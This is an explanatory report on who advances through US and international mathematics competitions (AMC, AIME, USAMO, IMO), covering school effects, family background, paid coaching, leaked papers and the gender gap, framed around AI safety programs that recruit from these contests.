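# Who reaches AI safety through mathematics competitions: family background, gender and country in youth talent searches

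## How mathematics competitions select students, and why AI safety programs recruit from them

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, whether through misuse or because a system pursues something its makers did not intend. Field-building means bringing people into a research field and training them. Some AI safety field-builders have run or funded free summer camps and selective scholarships for teenagers, and have looked for candidates among students who do well in mathematics competitions.

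AI safety programs that recruit from mathematics competitions rely on a selection that other people made for other purposes. Most of the sorting happens before the programs see any names, so it helps to know how the contests work.

### The American ladder

Mathematics contests for school students usually form a pyramid. Many students compete locally, fewer advance to national rounds, and the best few reach the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly world contest (Agarwal and Gaule, 2026, *Developing Math Talent Worldwide*). In the United States, the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) runs every step below the IMO.

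The first step is the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC). The AMC 12, open to students up to grade 12, has 25 multiple-choice questions in 75 minutes and covers the high school curriculum, excluding calculus. The AMC 10 is an easier version for grade 10 and below. According to MAA's *American Mathematics Competitions*, an educator at a school, college, math circle or learning center has to register the site and run either test, and a family whose school does not offer it has to find another site.

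Students who do well on the AMC 10 or AMC 12 are invited to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). It has 15 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing hardly helps. For the 2025-26 season, the MAA promised invitations to at least the top 5 percent on the AMC 12 and the top 2.5 percent on the AMC 10. The next level is the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), with a junior version, the USAJMO, for students who come up through the AMC 10. Each has six problems that require written proofs, over nine hours and two days. The MAA chose the 2026 USAMO field by adding a student's AMC 12 score to 20 times the AIME score. An AMC question is worth 6 points, so one AIME answer counted for more than three AMC answers. Another route is through Art of Problem Solving (AoPS), a company that sells competition books and online courses, which can nominate a few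 students from a separate talent search it runs.

The top olympiad scorers attend a summer training camp, the Mathematical Olympiad Program. There they take tests to qualify for further exams, which are used to choose the six members of the US team.

Ellison and Swanson (2016), in *Do Schools Matter for High Math Achievement?*, give the number of students at every step of selection in 2007. Nobody seems to publish a similarly complete set of counts for recent years, but several MAA notices give some of them. MAA's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026) puts yearly participation in the AMC at about 300,000. That figure covers all countries and all levels of the contest, including one for middle schools, so it is not comparable with the 2007 count of AMC 12 takers. The MAA invited about 600 students to the two olympiads of 2026. MAA's *2026 USAMO and USAJMO Invitations Determined*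 describes them as roughly the top 11 percent of AIME participants, which implies that about 5,500 students took the AIME. MAA's *2025 Mathematical Olympiad Program Participants* (2025) lists 63 students at the camp, leaving out any who did not want their names published.

| Step | 2007 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| AMC 12 | about 100,000 took it | no comparable count |
| AIME | about 8,000 invited | about 5,500 took it in 2026 (calculated) |
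| USAMO | about 500 | about 600 in 2026, including the USAJMO |
| Training camp | about 50 | at least 63 in 2025 |
| IMO team | 6 | 6 |

In 2007, between one in sixteen and one in eight students got through each step, and about one in 17,000 AMC 12 takers made the team. These figures overstate the openings for newcomers, because returning students take places that newcomers might have had. All six members of the 2026 team also appear on the list for the 2025 camp, and one of them was competing at the IMO for the fourth time.

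From February 2027, students will take the AIME on a computer at a commercial testing center and pay an $85 fee, with financial help available, according to *What is the AIME?* (Cheng, 2026), a guide from a test-preparation company. Fixed qualifying scores of 100 on the AMC 10 or 85 on the AMC 12, out of 150, will replace the percentages. AMC scores will no longer count towards the olympiads, so one AIME sitting will decide most invitations.

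The IMO, the top level of competition, admits up to six contestants from each country, regardless of the country's size. Contestants must be under 20 and not yet in university or other post-secondary study. The contest has six problems worth 7 points each, and about half of the contestants win a medal, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3. The 2026 contest had 666 contestants from 117 teams, which implies about 55 gold medals worldwide.

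### What a recruiter gets from the contests

Mathematics contests are useful to a small organization that wants to find a few dozen unusually able 16-year-olds but has no means of testing anyone. The contests have already tested students on hard problems and ranked them.

Difficult competitions distinguish between very strong students better than ordinary school tests, on which too many of them get nearly everything right and the rest is luck. Ellison and Swanson compare the AMC 12 with the mathematics part of the SAT, the US college admission test. Among students who retook the SAT after a perfect 800, only 15 percent scored 800 again, and the average retake score was 752. AMC 12 scores were much more consistent. Students who scored between 115 and 125 on the first 2007 date and tried again averaged 119. A score of 100 on the AMC 12 is about as hard to reach as an 800 on the SAT, although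 it takes only 14 correct answers out of 25. A score of 120 puts a student well above the 99.9th percentile.

The results of the top competitions are also public. An earlier version of *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) used a database of 37,244 participants from 141 countries, built from the websites of five international science olympiads. A recruiter could list the current year's participants from the same kind of websites in an afternoon.

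The newest version of the study, *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2025), reports that medallists from the international science olympiads, about 1,000 students a year, win 10 percent of the most prestigious science prizes. They win them at 20 times the rate of graduates of top universities. Of IMO gold medallists, 3 in 100 win such a prize, 60 times the rate for MIT alumni.

This is a reason for recruiters to use the contests, whether the contests make good scientists or only identify them. But the same figures mean that people without an olympiad medal won 90 percent of the prizes. Some of those winners had little chance of a medal because the olympiads were small until the 1990s. About 345 people took part in 1985, when only three of the five contests existed, compared with 1,800 across all five in 2022. Even allowing for this, a list of medallists is a good place to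 find talent but does not include all of it.

Counts of science prizes also don't measure who does useful work in AI safety. The 2024 version mentions that three members of OpenAI's founding team, Greg Brockman, Wojciech Zaremba and John Schulman, had taken part in olympiads. That is a reason to think olympiad alumni turn up where people build AI, but the three names were picked after the fact and don't show how often such students choose safety work or do it well.

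### Five places to lose a student

Gifted children can drop out at any of five selection stages on the way to a place at a camp or on a team. They have to hear of the contest, train for it, enter it, be chosen by the organizers, and accept the offer.

Even very able students can miss any of these stages. Hearing of the AMC depends largely on having a teacher who runs it. Access to training also varies. Agarwal and Gaule point out that ordinary curricula rarely include the techniques that contest problems need, and that most members of the US IMO team have been AoPS students. They describe a 16-year-old from Mindanao, in the southern Philippines, who would have to travel two to three days by ferry to Manila to join the national olympiad training. Entering a contest can also require money or a long drive. When the MAA moved the 2026 olympiads to 29 official sites, it chose them so that 95 percent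 of students would live within 120 miles of one, and found a sponsor to help pay for longer trips. At the last stage, a student with a place at a camp may still need a summer job, or have parents who have never heard of the camp's organizers.

An invented example shows how these losses add up. Two towns, Ashby and Benton, each have 1,000 equally able students who would all do well if they reached the end. At each stage, 90 percent of the remaining students get through in Ashby and 80 percent in Benton.

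| Students left after | Ashby | Benton |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hearing of the contest | 900 | 800 |
| Training | 810 | 640 |
| Entering | 729 | 512 |
| Being chosen | 656 | 410 |
| Accepting | 590 | 328 |

At each stage, 90 percent of Ashby's students pass and 80 percent of Benton's do, a gap that an observer might dismiss as small. By the end, Ashby has 1.8 times as many students left as Benton, even though the two towns had exactly the same talent.

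If a camp running the last two stages selected applicants from both towns at the same rate, and the same share of them accepted, its own procedure would be fair. It would still end up with 42 percent more students from Ashby, because 729 applicants came from there and only 512 from Benton. A program that repairs one stage for Benton and leaves the other four alone raises Benton's final number from 328 to 369, a worthwhile gain that closes only a small part of the gap.

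### Why small differences grow at the top

A second mechanism works without any losses along the way. It comes from the shape of the bell curve.

Suppose two groups of ten million people each have normally distributed scores with the same spread, and their averages differ by 0.2 standard deviations. (The standard deviation is the usual measure of spread; about two thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average.) This is a small difference. A person picked at random from the higher-scoring group would outscore a person picked at random from the other group about 56 percent of the time. This table shows how many people in each group score above a given cut-off, measured in standard deviations above the higher group's average.

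| Cut-off | Higher group | Lower group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000,000 | 4,207,000 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 227,500 | 139,000 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 13,500 | 6,870 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 317 | 133 | 2.4 |

The ratio of the higher group to the lower group grows at higher scores because a normal curve falls by a larger proportion with each step away from its center. At any given high score, the lower group is slightly further out on its own curve, where the proportional drop is steeper. If the averages are *d* standard deviations apart, the ratio at a score *x* standard deviations above the higher group's average is e raised to the power *dx* + *d*²/2. When *d* is 0.2, each further standard deviation multiplies the ratio by about 1.22.

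Unequal spread has a similar effect. If two groups have the same size and average but one has a standard deviation 10 percent larger, the more varied group has about 1.5 times as many people more than 2 standard deviations above the average, and more than four times as many above 4. Both cut-offs use the less varied group's standard deviation.

A score of 120 on the AMC 12 lies at or beyond the third line of the table, and the olympiads are further out. So we should expect groups that look nearly alike in a classroom to look quite different on an olympiad list. The two mechanisms also compound. If Ashby's students had also averaged 0.2 standard deviations above Benton's, selecting only those above a cut-off of 3 and then losing students at the same rates as before would have left about 3.5 students from Ashby for every one from Benton.

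The arithmetic is the same whatever makes the averages differ. Years of coaching could produce a gap of 0.2, and so could a difference in interest, schooling or anything else that moves scores, so a lopsided list of winners is not evidence for one cause over another. We also can't safely infer the gap in the population from the ratio on the list, because the people who take these tests chose to take them. Real scores may not follow a normal curve so far from the average, either. Ellison and Swanson found that differences in schools' average scores explained little of the difference in their numbers of top students.

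### Ability, opportunity and recruitment

People arguing about who ends up in these programs tend to conflate who has the ability, who gets to show it, and who is then recruited.

Contest results are direct evidence of ability only for students who had the chance to show it. For those students the evidence is rather good, since nobody solves olympiad problems by accident. A missing result is much weaker evidence that a student lacks ability. Agarwal and Gaule recount that the Iranian mathematician Maryam Mirzakhani did not at first excel at mathematics in middle school and preferred literature. Then Iran started olympiad training camps and university workshops for gifted students. Mirzakhani won IMO gold medals in 1994 and 1995 and later became the first woman to receive the Fields Medal, perhaps the highest honor in mathematics. A talent search that tested Tehran's schoolgirls a few years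 earlier might well have missed her.

Larger studies suggest that such cases are common. Ellison and Swanson compared schools with similar students and concluded that the observed high achievers are a small subset of the students who would have become high achievers in a different environment. Calaway, an economist, studied mathematics teachers who organize clubs and competitions and found that they can identify and develop exceptional students. The study also found that many such students have no mentor, although modest spending could reach them. These results mean that considerably more students could reach the top, and that who reaches it now depends partly on which adults were nearby. Neither result means that everyone has the same ability.

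Recruitment is separate from contest selection, and each program decides how to do it. A program can invite only IMO medallists or take anyone with a respectable AMC score. It can also advertise in places where no one takes the AMC. Camps such as SPARC and ESPR, which teach reasoning skills to mathematically gifted teenagers, have their own versions of the five stages, and a student who passes every olympiad round can still miss a camp because they never heard of it.

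## The American Mathematics Competitions: schools, family background and coaching

### Who can enter, and what it costs

Students can take the AMC only where an institution hosts it, and the MAA lets tutoring businesses act as hosts. Home-schooled students can take the test, but a home school can't host it, and a contestant's parent can't register a site. The adult in charge must belong to the host organization and can't be related to anyone taking the test. Students at American schools can qualify for rounds up to the USAMO whatever their nationality, but only US citizens and permanent residents can join the training camp or the IMO team.

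Hosting the AMC 12 is cheap. According to MAA's *AMC Registration + Information*, a site paid $55 to register for 2025-26 if it signed up by the end of September, $75 by mid-October and $115 after that, plus $30 for every ten students. A school that signed up early with ten students therefore paid $85, or $8.50 per student. That probably deters very few schools, but they also need a teacher who will fill in the forms, advertise the test and supervise it.

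Students whose schools don't take part depend on nearby hosts, whose fees and schedules differ. The University of Houston's *American Mathematical Association(AMC)* lists a $30 proctoring fee for the November 2026 tests and schedules them for 10 a.m. on a Thursday and Friday, so students have to miss class. UT Austin's *American Mathematical Competitions* lists the same tests at 6:30 p.m., with the host paying for everything.

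Participation in the AMC 12 appears to have fallen sharply. On the first of the contest's two dates, 74,665 students took it in 2011, according to MAA's *American Mathematics Competitions 2011 AMC 10 A Results*. In 2025, 20,438 students at 1,840 schools took it on the first date, according to *Solutions for Sale*, an investigation by Tatler, the student newspaper of Lakeside School in Seattle. It isn't clear how much of the drop is real and how much comes from a change in whom the organizers count. The number of schools seems to have fallen less than the number of students. In 2007, roughly 2,200 American schools used the first date, out of about 3,000 that gave the AMC 12.

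Figures on the contestants' families are harder to find. The MAA's records for 2007 contained each student's grade, gender and home zip code, but not income or ethnicity. Researchers have to infer family background from the students' schools and neighborhoods.

### Family background in the 2007 results

For the 2007 AMC 12, Ellison and Swanson matched each school to federal school records, census data for its zip code and its students' results on the SAT and ACT, the main college admission tests. They kept only coeducational public schools and dropped charter and magnet schools, which recruit students from outside a normal attendance area. They then checked the most surprisingly successful schools by hand and removed any with a special program likely to attract talented students from elsewhere.

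This restriction left 1,984 schools with 1,596 high scorers (students with at least 100 points out of 150), an average of 0.8 per school. It was necessary because a school that selects gifted students will have gifted students whatever it teaches them. But the dropped schools had over 40 percent of all the high scorers.

The sample is also unrepresentative of America. Only about one high school in ten offered the AMC 12, and those schools were larger and better off than average. Ellison and Swanson estimate that these schools nevertheless enrolled about half of the country's high-achieving students.

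The statistical model predicts a school's number of high scorers from its size and the characteristics of its students and area. Differences in these characteristics multiply the prediction. One extra percentage point of adults with graduate degrees goes with 7 percent more high scorers, and the increases compound, so ten extra points go with about twice as many (1.07 to the tenth power is 1.97). The table applies the same calculation to the other characteristics, each time holding the rest constant. A value of 1 would mean no difference.

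| Ten percentage points more of | Scores of 100 or more, multiplied by | Scores of 120 or more, multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Adults with graduate degrees | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Adults with bachelor's degrees | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Asian American students | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Black students | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Hispanic students | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Students qualifying for free school lunches | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The estimates for Black students are so imprecise that there may be no difference. The second column is based on only 211 students, and only its figure for bachelor's degrees differs reliably from the first column.

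Parents' education is by far the strongest predictor. After accounting for the other variables in the model, a zip code with a 10 percent higher median income had about 6 percent fewer high scorers. Ellison and Swanson suggest that the relationship may not be a straight line, since most of these schools are already in comfortable areas, or that the few schools in poor areas that offer the AMC are unusual. The model also holds education fixed, so it in effect compares a neighborhood of professors with an equally educated but richer neighborhood of lawyers, and it would not be surprising if the professors' children did better at mathematics contests. Schools with more students on free lunches had fewer high scorers, so poverty may still be a disadvantage.

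These facts about schools and zip codes make it likely that the high scorers had highly educated parents, but can't confirm it for any individual student.

### Similar schools with very different results

Even after these adjustments, schools with similar characteristics had very different numbers of high scorers. Ellison and Swanson call the remaining difference a school effect. It is a multiplier with an average of 1. Apart from luck, a school with an effect of 2 has twice as many high scorers as its characteristics predict.

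Luck is a serious problem with numbers this small. A school that should have 0.8 high scorers will have none at all in 45 years out of 100, through no fault of its own, so nobody can measure the effect of a typical school from one year's results. But it is possible to measure how much the effects vary across nearly 2,000 schools, because luck alone produces a known amount of spread. If the only thing at work were luck, the variance in the number of high scorers among similar schools would equal the average number. If schools also differ, the variance is

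average + *α* × average²

where *α* is the variance of the school effects. Among schools that should have two high scorers each, luck alone would give a variance of 2. Ellison and Swanson estimate *α* at 0.73, which raises it to 4.9. A school one standard deviation above the mean therefore has 85 percent more high scorers than predicted. For scores of 120 or more, *α* is 2.18.

A more flexible version of the model estimates that about 32 percent of schools produce high scorers at less than half the average rate for schools like them. More than 11 percent, or about 200 schools, produce them at over twice the average rate, and 1 percent at over five times. These shares depend somewhat on the sample and the method. *Top Math Achievers Are Spread Unevenly Across Similar Schools* (Robelen, 2012) gave figures from an earlier version of the study with 2,165 schools, in which 38 percent were under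 half the average and 2 percent were over five times the average.

Vestavia Hills High School, outside Birmingham, Alabama, is the most extreme case, with 19 high scorers where the model predicted 1.6. About 16 percent of adults in its area had graduate degrees, only slightly more than the 13 percent in the average school's zip code, and 5 percent of its students were Asian American.

### Is it the school?

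A school effect is the part of the difference between schools that the model can't explain. It could come from good teaching, but it could also come from factors unrelated to what the school does, which Ellison and Swanson spend much of their study trying to rule out.

Ellison and Swanson use scores of 120 to test whether school effects arise because some schools are better at getting students to take the AMC. A teacher who personally pushes every strong student to sign up will have more high scorers than an equally good teacher who only puts up a poster. But hardly anyone capable of a 120 skips the test, they argue, because reaching that level takes so much preparation. All 30 students who won or earned honorable mentions in Georgia's 2007 state contest had taken that year's AMC 12. So had 17 of the 20 winners in Massachusetts, and the other three were younger students who took the AMC 10.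 If uneven participation caused the school effects, their variance should shrink at 120, but it triples.

This deals with the participation problem fairly well. It is weaker evidence for Ellison and Swanson's suggestion that schools matter *more* at the very top. Differences in students' underlying ability would also widen the gaps between schools at a higher cut-off, just as small gaps between groups widen in the tail of a bell curve.

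Family sorting is a harder problem, because parents of gifted children may move to particular districts, and two areas with the same share of graduate degrees may contain very different numbers of mathematicians. To test this, Ellison and Swanson ran the same model on perfect scores in the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT. Unusually able students should raise both a school's AMC count and its count of perfect scores, whereas a good contest program should mostly raise the AMC count. The school effects for perfect scores had a variance of 0.23. Only 2 percent of schools had more than twice the expected rate of perfect scores, and 0.02 percent had more than five times that rate. If sorting affects both tests equally, it accounts for at most 32 percent of the variance in the AMC effects (0.23 divided by 0.73).

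Ellison and Swanson think even 32 percent is too high, since schools also differ in how well they prepare students for the SAT. But the calculation is right only if sorting affects both tests equally, and it may not. Getting an 800 on the SAT depends partly on avoiding careless mistakes, so the students who do are a broader group than the AMC's high scorers. If parents choose a district for its famous math team, they would raise its count of AMC high scorers a lot and its count of 800s very little, and 32 percent could be too low.

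They also compared girls with boys. Parents presumably choose where to live similarly for gifted daughters and gifted sons, so this sorting should concentrate both in particular schools to about the same degree. If girls are more concentrated than boys, the schools themselves are the more likely cause. The variance for girls was higher, at 0.95, but the sample included only 243 high-scoring girls, so the estimate is too noisy to be conclusive.

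Teaching mathematics well to all students may explain some of the difference between schools, but not most of it. Adding each school's average SAT or ACT score to the model lowers the variance from 0.73 to 0.57.

Finally, one enthusiastic student might get a group of friends interested, in which case the cluster would disappear when they graduated. A single year's data can't distinguish this from a good school, because both produce the same pattern of counts. Ellison and Swanson therefore added the results for 2003, when almost none of the 2007 students were in high school. They compared the variance of the school effects in single years (0.74) with the variance when both years were pooled (0.65). Pooling partly cancels out temporary differences between schools but preserves lasting ones. On their assumptions, the lasting part is 2 × 0.65 − 0.74 = 0.56, and the part due to friends influencing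 each other within a year group is 0.12. Among students scoring 120 or more, the figures are 1.05 and 0.43, so friends seem to matter more at that level.

The 2003 data are good evidence against a lucky year group but no evidence against sorting, since a district that attracted mathematicians in 2003 was probably still attracting them in 2007.

No experiment has tested how much schools affect who becomes a high scorer. The closest evidence comes from studies that compare students just above the entry mark for selective schools and gifted programs with students just below it. Ellison and Swanson cite three such studies, all of which found that admission had no effect on the test scores of students who barely got in. They reply that these students are not the ones who might score 120, and that the studies used tests of easier material. Both points are fair, but neither shows that a different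 school would have turned a particular student into a high scorer. Schools probably cause a good part of the difference, but nobody knows how large a part.

### Teachers who stay for decades

Ellison and Swanson also compared each of 20 of the most unexpectedly successful schools with a demographically similar school in the same state. The successful schools averaged 6.9 high scorers, and the comparison schools averaged 1.0. Most of the successful schools were ordinary local high schools, although one was near a national laboratory.

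Eight of the 20 schools had what Ellison and Swanson call a "star" teacher, and none of the comparison schools did. At Lincoln East in Nebraska, Leona Penner had spent over 40 years teaching the strongest students every year from seventh to tenth grade, with a special curriculum that emphasized number theory and proof. Kay Tipton founded the Vestavia Hills team in 1975. Martin Badoian's teams at Canton High School in Massachusetts won 19 state championships in 21 years, and he was still teaching at 86.

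The successful schools also split their mathematics classes into more levels, usually three instead of two. Five of them ran extra courses in problem solving or contest mathematics. At Vestavia Hills, students could take such a course every year in addition to their normal mathematics class, and it met daily before school or at lunch.

The evidence that star teachers explain a school's success is partly circular. A teacher counted as a star if, for example, the school's Wikipedia page named them or an outside website praised them, and winning 19 state championships makes that kind of recognition more likely. The comparison schools may have had equally devoted teachers whose teams lost.

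Calaway's study found that such teachers can develop exceptional students. Calaway had a better way of identifying these teachers, using the administrative records of another contest, Math League, because the AMC's published honor rolls don't name the teachers who ran the test. To trace students' results back to 1980, Calaway contacted thousands of current and former teachers in search of old printed honor rolls.

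If teachers like these do cause the results, other schools may struggle to reproduce them. A local official in Nebraska doubted that anyone could duplicate one star teacher's class after that teacher's retirement in 2012, according to the American Economic Association's *Why are some schools surprisingly good at producing star math students?* (2016). The extra courses look easier to copy, though it is hard to say how well they would work without the person who invented them.

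### Paid coaching

Ellison and Swanson had no data on what students did outside school, so their method would have credited a school with the effects of an excellent private academy nearby.

Competition training, whether from a school or a company, mostly means learning topics that ordinary classes skip and then working through old papers against the clock. Suppose students have to find the last digit of 7 to the power 2026. A trained student knows that the last digits of powers repeat, here 7, 9, 3, 1, and that 2026 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the answer is 9. A clever student without training might well discover the pattern, but that takes time, and the AMC allows an average of three minutes per question.

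Some of what coaches teach is test strategy, such as when to leave a question blank. A correct answer earns 6 points, a blank 1.5 and a wrong answer nothing, so a blind guess among five choices is worth only 1.2 points on average. A student who answers 14 questions correctly and leaves the other 11 blank scores 100.5, while one who guesses on all 11 averages about 97 and usually misses the cut-off for a high scorer.

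High AMC scores reflect mathematical skill more than test-taking tricks. In 2007, Georgia's state contest began with 1,440 students and ended with a test that included written proofs. The schools that took part had 20 students with AMC 12 scores of 120 or higher. Fifteen of these students finished in the top 30, so they could do more than pass a multiple-choice test, however they had prepared.

Students at a school like Vestavia Hills get this training as part of the school day. Others can buy it from AoPS, private academies or residential summer camps. Some camps, such as Canada/USA Mathcamp, reduce or waive their fees for families who can't afford them. Nobody seems to have surveyed what the families of high scorers spend on training or how many get financial help, even though people often blame paid coaching for the make-up of olympiad teams.

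The same businesses also help students enter. AoPS Academy, the company's chain of classroom centers, hosted the 2025-26 contests at its branch in Redmond, Washington, and paid the contest fee. Random Math, another academy, sells packages of contest entries that include the AMC. A family that uses such a center doesn't need a teacher at the local school to organize the contests.

Three of the six students on Canada's 2026 IMO team listed a private academy as their school, one of them alongside a public high school, according to the Canadian Mathematical Society's *Math Team Canada announced for the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad* (2026). All six attended schools in or just outside Toronto, an area with about a sixth of Canada's population. The list doesn't show whether the academies made these students good or attracted students who already were. Money is less of an obstacle once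 a student reaches the national team, since the trading firm Jane Street sponsors its training and travel.

Nearly all the evidence that paid training works lacks a comparison with similar students who didn't take it. Think Academy (2025), for instance, credits its own courses for its students' results in the AMC 8 and AMC 10. But families who pay for competition classes tend to have children who already like competitions, and many of those children would have done well anyway. Most members of the US IMO team have used AoPS, but for the same reason this doesn't show how much AoPS helped them. A trial that gave free AoPS courses to students in 44 countries is a much better kind of test.

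Coaching very plausibly raises scores, because it teaches exactly what the contests test. It is unknown how much of educated families' advantage comes from paying for coaching. Educated parents can also help by explaining the mathematics themselves, or just by knowing that the AMC exists.

### Papers for sale

In the last few years, some students have paid for the answers instead. Tatler's reporter joined groups on Discord, a chat platform, where sellers offered AMC papers before the tests. In November 2025 the solutions to one test cost between $200 and $400, roughly 25 to 50 times what a school paid to enter a student. The reporter later obtained a file with the real problems and solutions of the AMC 12 A, time-stamped a full day before the test. *In a Top Math Contest, the Cheaters Are Winning* (Javeri, 2026) reports similar offers on Reddit and on the Chinese platforms RedNote and WeChat.

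Sellers described bribing or impersonating school officials, or registering fake math circles, to get the papers early. They then paid university students who had done well in olympiads to solve the problems, often with the help of AI. Some sellers did none of this and kept the buyers' money.

The effect showed in the number of perfect scores on the AMC 12 A, which rose from fewer than 30 in 2022 to well over 300 in 2025, according to figures that Tatler quotes from The Free Press, which published Javeri's article. The Saratoga Falcon, a Californian school newspaper, puts the number at about 50 in a normal year and about 300 in 2025. Differences in difficulty between papers can't plausibly explain a jump this large. The honor roll for the top 1 percent required a perfect score.

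This hurts honest students because the next round has limited places. If the MAA invited the top 5 percent of the 20,438 students who took the first AMC 12 of 2025, about 1,020 students got places. If 200 of the perfect scorers had bought the answers, they took almost one place in five. A score of 150 on that test should impress a recruiter much less than one from 2007. The later rounds may not be safe either, since sellers also advertised those papers, at prices from $500 to tens of thousands of dollars.

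Even the AMC 8, the contest for younger students, has leaked. In January 2026, Chinese shopping sites were selling the answers for as little as 100 yuan (about 19 Singapore dollars), according to Diviyadhaarshini (2026), *Answers to 2026 top-tier US maths test popular among Singapore students leaked*. In Singapore, where tuition centers enter many of the contestants, twelve-year-olds can use their scores to apply to selective secondary schools.

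The MAA said in December 2025 that it had strengthened its security, and it now checks new test sites more thoroughly. To leave time for the checks in 2025, it required first-time hosts to register by October 15, while returning hosts had until October 28. A teacher at a new school who first heard of the contest after October 15 had to wait a year. Ellison and Swanson thought that the roughly 90 percent of American high schools without the AMC might contain many students who could have become high scorers at other schools.

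## Girls in the American contests, the IMO and girls' olympiads

The share of girls also falls at higher levels of the contests, and most of the drop comes after they enter. In 2007, girls made up 44 percent of the students who took the AMC 12 at American schools, so girls in general heard of the contest and signed up almost as often as boys. Only about one in ten of the 206 best scorers was a girl.

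### The gap at higher and higher scores

In the 2007 records that Ellison and Swanson used to compare schools, the number of boys for every girl rises with the score.

| Level reached in 2007 | Boys for every girl |
|---|---|
| Took the AMC 12 | 1.3 |
| 800 on the mathematics SAT | 2.1 |
| 100 or more on the AMC 12 | 4.2 |
| 114 or more | 6 |
| 130.5 or more | 9 |
| 136.5 or more | 18 |

Only five girls and 90 boys reached the last level, so three more girls would have lowered the ratio of boys to girls from 18 to about 11. But the 46 best scorers at American schools were all boys, and the AIME had a similar gap, with five girls and 80 boys solving at least 11 of its 15 problems. Students get three hours for the AIME, so speed probably isn't the only reason for the gap at the top.

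A 100 on the AMC 12 is about as hard to get as an 800 on the SAT, yet the gender gap is twice as wide. Very able girls may stay away from the contest, or they may enter without having learned the extra material. If staying away explained the whole difference, girls who could score 100 would have to enter half as often as boys who could. Girls who could score 130 would have to enter only a quarter as often as boys who could, which is hard to believe because hardly anyone that good skips the test.

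Many more girls who could score around 100 on the AMC may be missing from the contest than at higher scores. At schools that offer the AMC, only about 20 percent of students with an 800 on the SAT math section take it, according to Ellison and Swanson's *Dynamics of the Gender Gap in High Math Achievement* (2023).

### Nearly every school has a gap

At 122 of the 126 schools with eight or more high scorers, most of the high scorers were boys. One of the four exceptions was Canton High School in Massachusetts, where Martin Badoian taught and five of the nine high scorers were girls. With numbers this small, a few schools would have as many girls as boys by luck, so Canton's result may not be due to Badoian's teaching.

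After allowing for luck, Ellison and Swanson estimate that a high scorer at the average coeducational school has an 18 percent chance of being a girl, with a standard deviation across schools of 5 percentage points. Even a school two standard deviations above the average would have only 28 percent girls among its high scorers. Still, moving a school from one standard deviation below the average to one above would raise the girls' share from 13 to 23 percent, which would double the number of high-scoring girls if the number of boys stayed the same.

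The top girls in American contests come from very few schools. In 2007 and 2008 the United States sent teams of eight to the China Girls' Math Olympiad, roughly the best girls from the USAMO. Half of these girls came from about 20 schools that do exceptionally well in the contests. The boys on the IMO teams of those two years came from a much wider range of schools. Most of them had no schoolmate who qualified for the USAMO, while every girl on the China teams had at least one.

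That comparison covers just 13 girls and 10 boys, and the two groups weren't equally good. The boys were among the top dozen students in the country, while one of the girls had ranked around 170th. It is fairer to compare all the girls and boys who scored at least 130 on the AMC 12, since they all met the same standard. Nine schools with more than 25 high scorers each together had eight of the 14 girls at this level but 23 of the 115 boys. The 842 schools with six or fewer high scorers had 49 of the boys and none of the girls. If the girls had been distributed across schools in the same way as the boys, about six of them would have attended these 842 schools.

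A gifted girl at an ordinary school hardly ever gets to the top more or less alone, as a gifted boy sometimes does. Ellison and Swanson think it likely that the other 99 percent of schools contain many more girls who could have got as far with encouragement and teaching.

### From ninth to twelfth grade

In *Dynamics of the Gender Gap*, Ellison and Swanson linked students' AMC scores from 1999 to 2007, because a single year's results can't show when the gender gap appears. This let them compare how boys and girls with the same score one year did the next. The gap already existed in ninth grade, when students are about 14, and grew after that.

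| Students with the best scores in their grade | Girls in ninth grade | Girls in twelfth grade |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5,000 | 30.5% | 21.8% |
| Top 500 | 18% | 12% |
| Top 50 | 8% | 7% |

Much of the final gap must therefore arise before high school, which these data don't cover. Early rank also tends to last. About a quarter of the twelfth-grade top 50 had been in the top 50 in ninth grade, and Ellison and Swanson could trace only 5 percent to a ninth-grade rank outside the top 1,000.

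The 500th-best ninth grader ranks about 8,350th among contestants of all grades, and the 500th-best tenth grader about 3,230th, so a student who learns nothing for a year falls far behind others in their grade. Girls improved less than boys who started at the same rank. Among the top 5,000, girls' ranks a year later were on average 36 percent worse than those of boys with the same starting rank (95 percent confidence interval about 33 to 40 percent). If boys ranked 1,000th typically stayed there, girls who started at 1,000th would typically fall to about 1,360th. In the top 500, the difference was 38 percent, with a wider interval of 24 to 53 percent. Girls' results also varied less from year to year, so fewer girls made very large jumps.

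Girls were also slightly more likely to quit. On average, 32 percent of the top 5,000 didn't appear in the next year's records, including students who had moved or spelled their names differently. Girls were 2.3 percentage points more likely to disappear than boys with comparable scores (standard error 0.4). The difference was 0.5 points after ninth grade (standard error 0.6) and 4.5 points after eleventh (0.7). In the top 500 the estimate was 0.2 points with a standard error of 1.3, so the difference there could be zero or as large as in the top 5,000.

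Ellison and Swanson then estimated how much each of these patterns contributed to the fall in girls' share of the top 5,000, which averaged 3.1 percentage points a year. The estimates below add up to slightly less than that.

| What changed the girls' share of the top 5,000 | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Fewer girls climbed in from lower ranks | −3.6 |
| Fewer girls in the top 5,000 kept their place | −1.2 |
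| Fewer girls were among the high-scoring newcomers | −1.1 |
| More girls dropped out | −0.4 |
| More girls started just below the cut-off | +3.5 |

The last row needs explanation. Girls made up 26 percent of the top 5,000 tenth graders but 40 percent of those ranked between 5,001 and 20,000. The top 5,000 then became more male. If boys and girls had moved up and down at the same rates, it would have become more female, because some students move up from the lower group every year.

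Persuading every top girl to stay in the contests would therefore fix only a small part of the problem, because most of the loss comes from girls ranked 8,000th or 15,000th who could have moved up but didn't.

### Students who just miss the AIME

Disappointment may lead some students to quit. Students who score just below the cut-off for an AIME invitation are much like those who score just above it, so if the lower scorers quit more often, missing the cut-off is the likely cause.

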